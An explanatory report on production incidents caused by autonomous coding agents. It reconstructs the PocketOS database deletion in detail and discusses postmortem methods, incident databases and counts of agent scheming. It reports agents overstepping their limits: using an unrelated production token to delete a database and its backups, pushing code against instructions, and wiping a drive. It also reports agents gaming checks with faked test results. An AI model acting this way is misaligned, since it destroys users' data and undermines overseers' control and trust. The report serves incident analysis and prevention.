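# What production incident records reveal about how autonomous coding agents fail

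## Coding agents, production systems and the postmortem

A coding agent is a large language model that edits files, runs commands and calls outside services in a loop to finish a software task. Developers use agents to fix bugs and write features, and some also let them manage the servers and databases the software runs on. Agents have destroyed some of those systems. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that in April 2026 an agent used a single request to the hosting provider to delete the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Engineers who run large online services already investigate such events by writing a postmortem, an account of the incident's timeline, impact, contributing factors and corrective actions.

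### How an agent carries out a task

An agent consists of a model, which takes in and produces text, and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and applies permission rules. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and found the same seven subsystems in nearly all of them. One subsystem determines which commands run, which wait for approval and which the harness refuses. A harness from one company can run a model from another, as the Cursor editor does with Anthropic's Claude models, so the model's name alone does not identify the agent.

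When a developer types "fix the failing tests", an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the harness adds a good deal of text before the model receives the request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what goes into the prompt in OpenAI's Codex: standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may request, a note on permissions, the current folder, and finally the user's message.

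The model cannot run anything itself. It returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, which here might be `npm test`, the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests. The harness checks the request against its permission settings, runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The prompt now includes the error messages, so the model might next request a search for the relevant source file, then an edit to that file, then a second test run. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call, and the harness shows that message to the developer.

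The central loop of a coding agent is small. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a research agent whose loop takes 18 lines of Python, and it solved 8 of 10 test tasks. But Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single instruction before it hands control back to the user.

The model retains nothing between requests, so the harness resends the history each time. Each model also has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once. When the history approaches that limit, the harness replaces it with a summary, which Anthropic warns may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation. A developer who wrote "leave the live database alone" early in a session therefore cannot assume that the instruction is still in the prompt a few hours later.

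### Permissions and credentials

Permission settings take effect after the model requests an action and before the harness executes it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, when the model requests `npm test`, the harness displays the command and waits. The developer can approve it once, choose "don't ask again" to approve all commands of that form, switch to a mode in which a second program reviews most actions, or refuse. An approval gate is a point where an action waits until a person or program allows it. The harness saves a "don't ask again" answer as a rule that also covers future sessions in the same project.

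According to Anthropic's documentation on permissions, the harness enforces these rules, while an instruction in the prompt or a project file only influences what the model attempts. An instruction such as "Never delete anything" therefore does not stop the harness from running a delete command if the model outputs one.

Credentials determine what a command can affect. A credential is a password, key or token that lets whoever holds it act on a system. Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from the same terminal. If a file on the developer's laptop holds a token for the company's cloud account, an agent that can read the file can use the token.

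The service that receives a request checks its token but cannot reliably tell whether a person, a script or an agent sent it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that when an authenticated caller requests a change through the programming interface (API) of the hosting company Railway, the change happens. Automated deployment scripts had relied on that arrangement for years. Restrictions inside the harness may also leave gaps. Codex runs its own shell commands in a sandbox, which limits access to files and the network, but Bolin points out that the sandbox does not cover external tools that the user connects. Those tools have to enforce their own limits.

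### Production, backups and infrastructure in code

Production is the live system that users depend on, and staging is a copy where engineers test changes first. An agent that wipes a staging database usually sets the team back an afternoon, but the same command in production can stop a business. Separating the two protects production only if the credentials used for staging don't also work there. Railway, for example, issues some tokens that cover a single project and others that cover a whole account, and an account-wide token gives access to both staging and production. The commands for wiping the two databases may differ only in a string of letters and digits.

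Engineers use the term blast radius for everything one mistaken action can change or destroy before further authorisation is needed. Backups limit the damage only if the same action cannot change or destroy them too. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of the company's book on running reliable services, defines a backup as a copy that an application can load again. A copy that cannot be loaded is an archive, which is useful to auditors but of little help during an outage.

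Replication, which keeps several synchronised copies of a database, is no substitute for backups. It protects against a broken disk or a fire in one building, but it also carries a mistaken deletion to every copy, probably before anyone can isolate the problem. According to Google's chapter, replicating a database transaction may take seconds, exporting a snapshot 40 minutes, and copying the underlying file system hours. A team that restores from the latest export may lose up to 40 minutes of data, and loading the copy also takes time.

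None of this is unique to AI. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion. Copies in a different region did not prevent the loss, and the fund recovered because it also kept a backup with another company (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra*, 2024). Google's chapter recommends soft deletion as an additional layer of protection ahead of backups. The system marks data as deleted and destroys it only after a delay, so that someone can reverse the mistake.

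A single command can do more damage when infrastructure is defined in code. A team describes its servers, networks and databases in text files, and a tool creates them so that nobody has to set them up by hand. One common tool is HashiCorp's Terraform. Its `plan` command compares the description with what exists, and `apply` makes the changes. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* explains that `destroy` removes everything the project manages. HashiCorp adds that people would not normally want to do this to long-lived production systems, and that the command is meant for clearing away temporary ones.

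Terraform uses a record called the state to determine what to remove. According to a HashiCorp tutorial, `destroy` terminates all the resources in that record but not those managed by other projects. The command `terraform destroy` looks the same whether the state lists one test server or a company's entire platform, so a person who reads only the command before approving it cannot tell how much it will delete.

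### The postmortem

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the discipline of keeping large computer services running by engineering methods: numerical targets for reliability, monitoring, deliberate fault injection to test defences, and a written review after failures. Google developed it and published its practice in a 2016 book, Murphy, Beyer and colleagues' *Site Reliability Engineering*. The chapter on reviews, Google's *Postmortem Culture*, advises teams to decide before anything goes wrong which events require a postmortem. Its common triggers are:

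- an outage or slowdown that users can see, beyond a set threshold
- data loss of any kind
- a case where the engineer on call had to step in, for instance to roll back a release
- a repair that took longer than a set time
- a failure of monitoring, which usually means that a person found the problem by hand.

Anyone with a stake in the service may also request a postmortem. When an agent deletes a production table, the incident will often meet several of these conditions.

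A postmortem records an incident's events, impact and causes, what people did to limit or repair the damage, and the follow-up work that should prevent another incident. The account is organized around a timeline. *Debriefing Facilitation Guide* (Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg, 2016), written at the online marketplace Etsy, has the people closest to the event draft the timeline from chat transcripts, graphs, logs and timestamped actions. The example postmortem in Google's book concerns a Shakespeare search service. It gives the date, authors and status, then a one-sentence summary (search was down for 66 minutes after the discovery of a new sonnet), then the impact, which was an estimated 1.21 billion lost queries and no lost revenue.

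At Google, senior engineers review a draft postmortem before it circulates. They check whether the key data was preserved, the impact assessment is complete, the causal analysis goes deep enough and the planned fixes have the right priority. An outsider can usefully make the same checks on a published account of an agent incident, since many such accounts have had no reviewer.

### Why postmortems are blameless

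A blameless postmortem identifies what contributed to the incident without accusing any person or team of bad conduct. Google traces the practice to healthcare and aviation. John Allspaw, then at Etsy, argued for using it in software in a 2012 essay, which he later reposted on his site, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*.

Allspaw argues that an engineer who expects to be punished for setting off an outage will leave out details that no log contains: what they expected the command to do, what they assumed about the system, what they saw, and in what order they understood it. Managers then know less about how people actually do the work, weaknesses stay hidden, and the next failure becomes more likely. Allspaw assumes that the action made sense to the engineer at the time, because otherwise they would not have taken it. The review has to find out why it made sense.

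Allspaw argues that this does not let careless people off, because engineers remain responsible for giving a full account and helping to design the remedy, and they do so more willingly when they feel safe. The evidence for this is practitioners' experience. Google's chapter credits its postmortem culture with fewer outages but gives no figures, so the reasoning about incentives is plausible but the size of the benefit is unknown.

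Blameless postmortems are still useful when an agent ran the command. Somebody wrote the instruction, chose the permission mode and left the token on the disk, and an investigator needs that person to speak without fear of losing their job. Saying "the AI did it" can also be a form of blame. It resembles what Allspaw, borrowing from the safety literature, calls a first story, an explanation that stops at human error. In a second story, investigators treat the error as an effect of weaknesses deeper in the organisation and look for them.

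### Contributing factors and root causes

*How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998), a short treatise by a physician concerned with patient safety, argues that it is fundamentally wrong to attribute an incident to a single root cause, as many organisations do. Hospitals, power plants and other hazardous systems have layers of defence, so one fault rarely gets through. A disaster requires several faults together, each necessary but none sufficient, and nothing in the structure of the event marks one of them as the real cause. On Cook's account, choosing a single cause meets a social need to blame something specific.

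Google's own cases fit this description even though its template has a field for "root causes". In the Shakespeare example, that field lists exceptionally high load combined with a resource leak. The later SRE Workbook also has a chapter titled *Postmortem Culture*, which includes a case study of a routine equipment removal. Insufficient rate limits allowed a bug in the maintenance automation to take thousands of production servers offline at once.

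If every factor was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the accident, but that doesn't justify fixing the easiest one and moving on. According to Cook, the same accident was unlikely to recur anyway, because the mix of hidden faults keeps changing, and a barrier at the very end of the chain does little against the next combination. The barrier may even add complexity that makes other faults harder to see. Cook argues from general experience and presents no measurements, but a team can easily follow the practical advice to list every condition that mattered before choosing which to change.

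Practitioners disagree about what a postmortem should produce. Google wants prioritized follow-up actions. Allspaw and colleagues tell facilitators that a debriefing is for learning, and that pressure to produce fixes gets in the way. For agent incidents, the useful unit of analysis is the contributing factor, a condition without which the incident would not have happened or would have been less severe. Severity is part of the definition because a condition such as a missing backup does not cause a deletion but can make the loss permanent.

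Cook also warns that hindsight makes the signs that pointed to an outcome look far more obvious than they did to the people involved. A reader who knows that the database was deleted will easily spot the command that deleted it, even though it was one line among hundreds in the log.

### What an agent changes

In Cook's account, practitioners are the last defence, and they usually stop a dangerous sequence of events that gets past the technical safeguards. They need time to do so, but an agent can issue its next command as soon as the previous one returns, and Anthropic's definition of agentic coding allows for a user who has stepped away. A developer who is watching can press Escape to cancel the running command, but that does not undo a deletion that a cloud provider has already carried out. Claude Code saves copies of files before editing them and can restore those copies, though it cannot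 do this for databases, outside services or deployments.

Abdelwahab also observes that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to continue and may make matters worse. This is an interested party's impression, since Abdelwahab writes for the company whose API carried out the PocketOS deletion and gives no counts, but an investigator can check it against any transcript. When the damage takes seconds, most of the useful questions are about what people decided beforehand: which credentials the agent could reach, which actions needed approval, and whether anyone could undo a deletion.

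Allspaw's method depends on interviews, which have no counterpart for the model. An engineer can remember what they were thinking. When someone asks an agent why it deleted a table, the harness sends the model the conversation so far with the question added, and the model generates new text. That text may be a plausible reading of the log, and may include an apology, but it is not a recollection. Valente's point about memory applies here too, since the model has nothing from the earlier request except what the harness sends back to it.

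These failures leave a better written record than most human errors do. Claude Code stores each message, tool call and result in a plain text file on the user's machine, and Codex keeps summaries of the model's reasoning in the conversation alongside the commands. Text that the model produced before the deletion is stronger evidence than an explanation requested afterwards, although it is also model output and may not reflect what determined the command. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents in companies, argues that analysis of an agent failure has to reconstruct the cognitive context as well as the state of the system. In practice, an investigator has to establish what was in the prompt when the model produced the command, and what a summary had already removed. The investigator should copy the session file before asking the agent anything, because resuming the session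 appends new messages to the same conversation.

Rerunning the agent is a weak check on such a reconstruction. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) notes that the record of one successful run may not show whether another run would produce the same result, and the same holds for a failed run. Jarmak's review of 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records also found that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. This is a reason to interview the people who set up the agent as carefully as Allspaw would interview the engineer at the keyboard.

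The remaining difference is scale. An engineer who causes an outage works for one employer, and a good postmortem there may be enough to prevent a repeat. The same model and harness are used by thousands of deployers, the organisations and people who put agents to work on their own systems. A change by the vendor can reach many of them at once. For example, from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start by default in the mode where a classifier, rather than the user, reviews most actions. This weakens Cook's reassurance that an identical accident is unlikely, because some of the faults that combine to cause an accident are now the same everywhere. After a postmortem, a deployer can replace a token or tighten a rule, but it cannot retrain the model or change the default settings for other deployers. The vendor can do both, but it may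 never see the postmortem unless the deployer sends it.

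## Deciding what counts as an agent incident and how far to trust the report

An investigator first has to decide whether an event is an agent incident. Headlines are a poor guide, because people say "AI caused it" both when an agent deletes a database and when engineers break something while fixing a flaw that an AI model found. These events need very different remedies, so it helps to record how directly the AI contributed to the harm.

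### Four degrees of involvement

AI can contribute to an incident in four ways:

- Direct action: the model requested the command that did the damage and the harness ran it, as in the PocketOS deletion.
- Advice: a person read the agent's recommendation and acted on it.
- Shipped code: a person released code that an agent had written, and the code failed in production.
- Background: AI affected the circumstances, for example by finding the security flaw that engineers were rushing to fix, but did not recommend, write or carry out the change that failed.

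To classify an event, an investigator traces the harmful change back to whatever issued it. A person and an agent may use the same token, so the investigator has to match the time of the request against the agent's session file. If the harness ran the command, the event is direct action rather than advice, even if a developer clicked "approve". Code that an agent releases without permission is also direct action. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) lists a user's report of a Gemini agent that pushed code straight to a production repository although its instructions forbade this.

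The degrees call for different fixes. Narrower credentials limit what an agent can delete, but they don't help with a bug in code that a colleague reviewed and released. Some events fit two degrees, as when an agent writes a faulty script and runs it the next day. The investigator can then record direct action and note the script as a contributing factor. If the evidence is missing, it is better to record "unknown" than to guess.

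The investigator also has to decide whether an event must have caused harm to count as an incident. Near misses are worth recording because they expose the same weak permissions as accidents, but counting the two together overstates the damage.

### The US outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, Americans lost access to email, bank accounts and flights within a few days. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that people online blamed AI agents almost immediately. The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing.

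*Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) collects what was known about nine of the outages by 18 November. Fuller explanations of two came later. Microsoft (2026) issued a final report on one on 20 November, and the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explained the other to Congress on 1 December, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). The table gives the latest stated cause for each outage.

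| Organisation | Date | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12 November | A hidden Windows defect, which made servers unresponsive under increased load |
| FAA | 13 November | Installation of a new router on a flawed fibre optic line |
| Workday | 13 November | Services at a disaster recovery site unexpectedly wrote to production databases |
| Anthropic | 13 November | None; status pages mention only "elevated errors" |
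| United Airlines | 16 November | A technology problem, with no detail |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug in on-premise hardware systems |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | A software patch for flaws in the programming language PHP, according to press reports |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update |
| Marriott | 17 November | None |

None of these explanations involves an agent running a harmful command. The link to AI is a claim that organisations broke their own systems while hurrying to fix flaws AI models had found. Wall Street executives and the NSA told members of Congress this, according to a Washington Sun story that cites three sources and is quoted in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026). When Hochstein compiled the list of nine outages, only the NSA's had been explicitly reported to involve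 vulnerability patching.

Some named officials and executives have since supported all or part of the claim. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also blamed AI-related security patching for recent banking glitches, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026). The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, went further, attributing the week's disruptions generally to patching on a "much larger scale" than before, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026).

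That general version does not match what the organisations disclosed. Walker's article also attributes most of the outages to patching, but it does not mention a patch when it lists the causes for Chase, United, the FAA and Microsoft. A patch may have introduced JPMorgan's bug, but the bank did not say so. Liz Fong-Jones of the monitoring company Honeycomb told Walker that the outages were cascading failures, a decades-old problem in which one overloaded part pushes its traffic onto the next. She said they had nothing to do with AI-written code.

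On this evidence, the NSA and Bank of America cases belong under background involvement, and the Microsoft, FAA and Workday cases are not AI incidents. The record has too little detail to classify the United, Marriott and Anthropic cases. The NSA classification is provisional because, as Forlini notes, nobody outside knows what output the AI tools gave the people who approved the fixes. The case would move to advice if an engineer applied a patch because a model recommended it, or to shipped code if a model wrote the patch.

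The headlines left out these differences. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes system updates meant to thwart future AI attacks, but its title blames AI for the outages themselves. Repetition also made the evidence look stronger than it was. Tangermann, Forlini and Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, all repeated the Washington Sun's story, so a reader who saw it in several places still had one report with three unnamed sources.

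The week may not have needed a common explanation. Downdetector, a site that collects users' complaints about online services, received nearly 6 million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. Yet Walker reports that there were three major outages in the preceding 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

### Accounts by operators, users and insiders

The operator's own postmortem is usually the best source, because the operator has the logs and can interview the staff. In its final report, Microsoft identifies the defect and three conditions that together exposed it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the affected servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says the combination would have been harmless without the defect. Outsiders can check an explanation this specific against other evidence, such as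 when users lost service.

But operators choose what to disclose and to whom. Microsoft released its preliminary report only to customers, while the public had an abridged version on X and a copy someone posted to Reddit. Hochstein could find no public report from Workday, so he relied on press coverage and a notice from Florida Atlantic University, a Workday customer.

Early statements about a cause also change. A day after the FAA halted flights, the Transportation Secretary blamed a faulty router during routine maintenance, as Boggs reported in *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (2026). By 18 November the working hypothesis was that a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, had set off a flood of connection attempts. In December the head of the FAA added the flawed fibre line to the explanation. These versions may all be partly true, but each would suggest a different repair, so an investigator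 should date every stated cause and check for later ones.

Posts by affected users are often the first evidence of an agent incident, and may include the commands the agent ran. But they rarely show the whole session, and the user may not know, or may choose not to say, how the agent got its access. Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn of doctored screenshots, exaggerated claims and ordinary errors that users mistake for scheming. They consider public links to a chatbot conversation more reliable because users cannot edit them, but many agent sessions run in a terminal and leave only a screenshot.

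Issue trackers, where users report faults to a software project, hold more technical accounts of the same kind. In one report on the tracker for Claude Code, a user asked the agent to close a single cryptocurrency position, but it moved about 1,446 USDT, a dollar-linked token, into another of the user's trading accounts. Another user reported that the agent deleted large parts of a Windows drive during a session left alone for about 40 minutes. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) cite both in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, along with a report that Claude Code created a Google Cloud project without authorisation. They concede that the exact trigger in that case remained unclear. A tracker gives each report a number, a date and a place for the vendor to answer, but the report is still one person's unverified account.

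Leaked documents and anonymous insiders can supply facts a company would rather withhold. But readers can't see what the leaker left out, and the company may be unwilling to publish the records that would confirm or refute the leak. A document written during the incident deserves more weight than an insider's later memory of it, but both need confirmation from someone with different interests.

### Incident databases

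The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor are good places to find cases. Both rely mainly on other people's reports, so they are weaker evidence of what happened.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) concerns an outage at Amazon whose cause the company disputes. Its human-edited description uses "reportedly" and "allegedly" throughout and includes Amazon's denial. The entry lists five reports, but at least three retell a single Financial Times story and a fourth is Amazon's rebuttal of it. The database's machine-made classification gives the main cause as "AI" without mentioning the dispute, so anyone who counts causes from the classifications alone would miss the caution in the text. The editors created the entry in April 2026 for an event in mid-December 2025, a delay that affects comparisons of recent months.

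The OECD monitor automates more of the work, using software to collect news stories and a model to write the summary and the explanation of why the event qualifies. In the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, both are labeled "AI generated", and the listed industries include real estate, although PocketOS makes car rental software. The OECD states that these entries do not represent its official views. An investigator should use them to find the underlying articles and cite those instead.

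Incident collections also draw on one another. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is an entry about the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, which counted incidents, so the monitor has logged the study itself as an incident. Halamish and Tokarev drew on the OECD's data, the AI Incident Database and AI safety research. A report of one deleted database can pass from a user's post into a study, a news story and a company's total, and it will be counted again each time unless the compilers notice the repetition.

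### Who counted, and how

Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, a data security company. They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort them, and reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

The 188 figure is hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev define it in one place as cases of direct harm to an organisation and in another as cases involving corporate production environments. Their three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, a total of 218. Some incidents may belong to two categories, but they do not explain the discrepancy. The cases also extend beyond coding agents to include robotaxis that stranded passengers and a trading agent that lost 62% of its capital. Three cases involve runaway loops that each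 cost exactly $47,000, which suggests that one incident may have been counted more than once. The 65 cases of deletion and code destruction, most of them by coding agents, are the most relevant to production failures.

Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series about the problem that the company's Agent Guardian product addresses, so Cyera gains if companies worry about agent incidents. That interest does not discredit the individual cases, many of which anyone can look up, but it is a reason to check the report's total before repeating it.

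Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, describe their method in much more detail. They searched X for posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI together with either scheming or a strong reaction and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap model cut the 3,391,950 results to 183,420, and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. The team defines scheming as covertly pursuing goals that differ from what developers or users intend. They kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged duplicates, which left 698 incidents.

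Of those, 516 scored 5, the lowest passing score. A 5 means that the post contains clear evidence and an innocent explanation is less likely, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the report's credibility in some doubt. One incident scored 8 and none scored 9. The team tested the scoring on 52 posts. The model's agreement with the consensus of two human reviewers was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, and the reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.70. The model therefore applied the scoring rules about as a person would, but this agreement is not evidence that the events took place as the posts described.

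The count also measures something different from what a reliability engineer would want to know. The scoring model was instructed to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors and give them lower scores, so the count should exclude many accidents, yet it includes chatbots that have never touched a production system. The authors concede that the worst harms in their data, including deleted databases, may result from poor understanding of instructions rather than scheming. The UK's AI Security Institute funded the work, and the authors recommend more investment in this kind of monitoring, so they too have a stake in the result, though they don't use it to sell a product. For comparison, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention.

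Surveys reach companies that never post about their failures. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published in October by the technology publication LeadDev, reports on a survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools. Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies in July and August, and 81% said their organisation had suffered a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

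"Linked to" could cover any of the four degrees, and the respondents judged the link themselves. A company with one brief outage counts the same as a company with fifty. On another question, about advice, 93% said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue's root cause. Both answers suggest a need for better debugging, so Undo gains from them.

Surveys by other vendors with a commercial interest in the findings have similar results. Qodo's *The AI Coding Paradox*, based on 500 US respondents, reports that 89% of organisations have had an AI-related production incident. It recommends investing in automated verification, which Qodo sells. In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), 78% of respondents report more incidents with AI-generated code, and 96% consider observability, which New Relic sells, imperative.

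### Why a pile of incidents gives no failure rate

Suppose that in one month the public hears of 40 databases deleted by agent A and 10 deleted by agent B, and that developers ran A 4 million times and B 200,000 times. Although A has four times as many known deletions, B is five times as dangerous per run, with 50 known deletions per million runs compared with A's 10.

Now suppose that half of A's deletions become public but only a tenth of B's, because B's users work at banks that forbid such posts. The true totals are 80 and 100, or 20 and 500 per million runs, and B is 25 times as dangerous. In general:

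public incidents = runs × failure rate × share of failures that become public

A collection of incidents gives only the number of reported failures. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in their first month and 319 in their last, a 4.9-fold rise. If agent runs had tripled and users had become 1.6 times as likely to post about a failure, the count would have risen almost as much with no change in the failure rate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare the rise with a 1.7-fold increase in posts that passed the first screening, which helps to rule out a general increase in complaints as the explanation. But they have no count of runs and acknowledge that wider use could explain the trend. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they connect with the spread of coding agents in companies.

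A survey has a denominator, but it counts companies rather than runs. If each company released 1,000 agent-written changes in six months and one change in 500 caused an incident, about 86% of the companies would have at least one incident to report, even though 99.8% of the changes caused none. Undo's 81% is therefore compatible with either a low or a high failure rate per change.

AI vendors hold some of the missing data, because they can count sessions. A deployer can calculate a rate for its own systems if it records every run and every failure, including those it repaired quietly. Even without a count of total runs, a public case can show that a failure is possible. For example, one well-documented deletion is enough to show that a given set of permissions allowed it.

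### Cases that stay hidden

The public record over-represents failures that are sudden and visible. A developer whose drive has been erased has a reason to post about it and a screenshot to show. Confidentiality rules stop many professional developers from sharing anything, and less technical users may not realise that an agent did something unusual. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of their cases, probably because it relies on news coverage, which favours deaths and human stories over technical faults.

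Halamish and Tokarev expect leaked secrets and bypassed access rules to be the most under-reported incidents. A company that finds a password in an agent's output can replace it the same day and tell nobody. If an agent gives itself wider permissions and nothing breaks, an engineer may change them back without reporting it. Their collection contains 22 exposures of data or secrets and 65 cases of deletion and code destruction, but that ratio may depend more on which incidents people publish than on how often each kind happens.

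Near misses are also unlikely to appear, since customers have little reason to complain about a deletion that someone reversed from a backup within minutes. Other failures stay hidden even from the deployer. Halamish and Tokarev list 23 cases of what they call silent integrity failure, such as invented records that pass for real data or faked test results that conceal broken code, but their list includes only failures that somebody eventually noticed.

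## Reconstructing an incident: the PocketOS database deletion

The PocketOS deletion is worth examining in full because the company that lost the data and the company that hosted it both published accounts within days, though neither published its logs. The accounts establish most of the sequence of events but leave some questions open, including how an agent working on a staging task came to delete a production database.

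### The first-hand accounts

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the earliest account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X on Saturday 25 April 2026. The hosting company, Railway, answered the following Tuesday with Abdelwahab's blog post, and described its fix in *Changelog #0288* (2026). Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, also gave ABC News a statement, which Leib (2026) quotes in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*.

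The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor made by Anysphere, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Neither company appears to have published an account of the incident. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), remarked on their silence after the data was recovered.

Crane wrote during an emergency and had already contacted lawyers, while Railway was defending its product. Each side's admissions are therefore stronger evidence than its accusations. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that Crane told a critic PocketOS's mistake was "having a production key on our computer". Railway admits that its API deleted storage volumes immediately and irreversibly, although its dashboard gave users 48 hours to reverse the same action.

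### The timeline

A volume, in Railway's terms, is the persistent storage attached to a service, and PocketOS's production database was on one.

| Date (2026) | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Crane creates a Railway token for adding and removing custom domains. It stays in a file on a PocketOS computer. | Crane, Abdelwahab |
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | During a routine staging task, the agent runs into a credential mismatch. | Crane |
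| The same afternoon | The agent looks for a token, finds Crane's in a file unrelated to the task, and sends Railway one `volumeDelete` request. The production volume and its backups disappear from PocketOS's view. | Crane, Abdelwahab |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Cooper and Railway's head of solutions on X. Cooper replies that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". | Crane |
| Saturday 25 April | PocketOS runs on a three-month-old backup. Crane publishes the post more than 30 hours after the deletion, with no answer yet on whether Railway can recover the rest. | Crane |
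| Sunday 26 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data. | Leib |
| Tuesday 28 April | Railway publishes its explanation. | Leib |
| Friday 1 May | Railway announces a 48-hour delay on volume deletions through the API. | Railway |

The worst effects came on Saturday morning, when people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Every reservation from the previous three months was missing. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe was still billing companies that had signed up in the past 90 days, even though their accounts were missing from the restored database.

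### Conflicts between the accounts

Reports disagree about the date of the deletion. Crane's post implies Friday, 24 April 2026, by calling 23 April "the day before our incident" and placing the deletion on a Friday afternoon. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* both give 24 April. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but that was a Saturday. Leib calls Sunday the day after the incident, apparently mistaking the date of Crane's post for that of the deletion. The OECD entry appears under 27 April. Tom's Hardware also shows that date on Crane's recovery announcement, which Leib places on Sunday, 26 April, though time zones could explain that difference.

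The "30-hour outage" in the OECD entry is a misreading of how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote his post. By then customers were working again on the old backup, but the missing data came back only the next day. The full disruption therefore lasted about two days, with partial service for some of that time. Nobody has published the hour at which PocketOS came back online.

Crane and Cooper agree that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of their conversation, a period that excludes most of the time PocketOS spent waiting. Crane said Cooper acted "the moment he found out". But in an earlier post, Crane wrote that Cooper had replied on X shortly after the deletion on Friday, and also complained that Cooper, Railway's chief executive, had not responded publicly. Perhaps Cooper answered the first message without grasping how serious the incident was.

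Accounts differ more seriously on how much data was permanently lost. On Saturday Crane described a three-month gap. Abdelwahab wrote on Tuesday that the customer was back "with all their data", and PC Gamer says that Railway found a more recent backup. But IANS Research's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), dated 4 May, still describes the company as running on a three-month-old copy with significant gaps. IANS Research was probably repeating Crane's first post, which was out of date by then. Crane announced the recovery himself, and he would have had good reason to complain if months of bookings had still been missing.

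The claim that Railway recovered "all" the data is harder to verify, because Railway has not said when it made the copy it used. PocketOS's customers presumably also entered new bookings over the weekend, which someone then had to merge with the recovered data. Railway recovered the missing three months, but it is unknown whether any data from the final hours before the deletion was lost.

Crane and Railway give compatible accounts of the credential. Crane says the token was for custom domains, and Railway says it allowed any action in the account. They disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited power, and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but admitted that the screen for creating them did not make the difference obvious.

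The documentation supports each of them in part. In August 2025, Railway's *Public API Reference* already warned that a personal token had access to all of its owner's resources, and it described team tokens with narrower access. But users could choose only which resources a token could reach, not what it could do to them. Months before the incident, users in the forum thread *API Token Read Only Access*, started by mariocodesforfun, were asking for tokens that could read but not delete.

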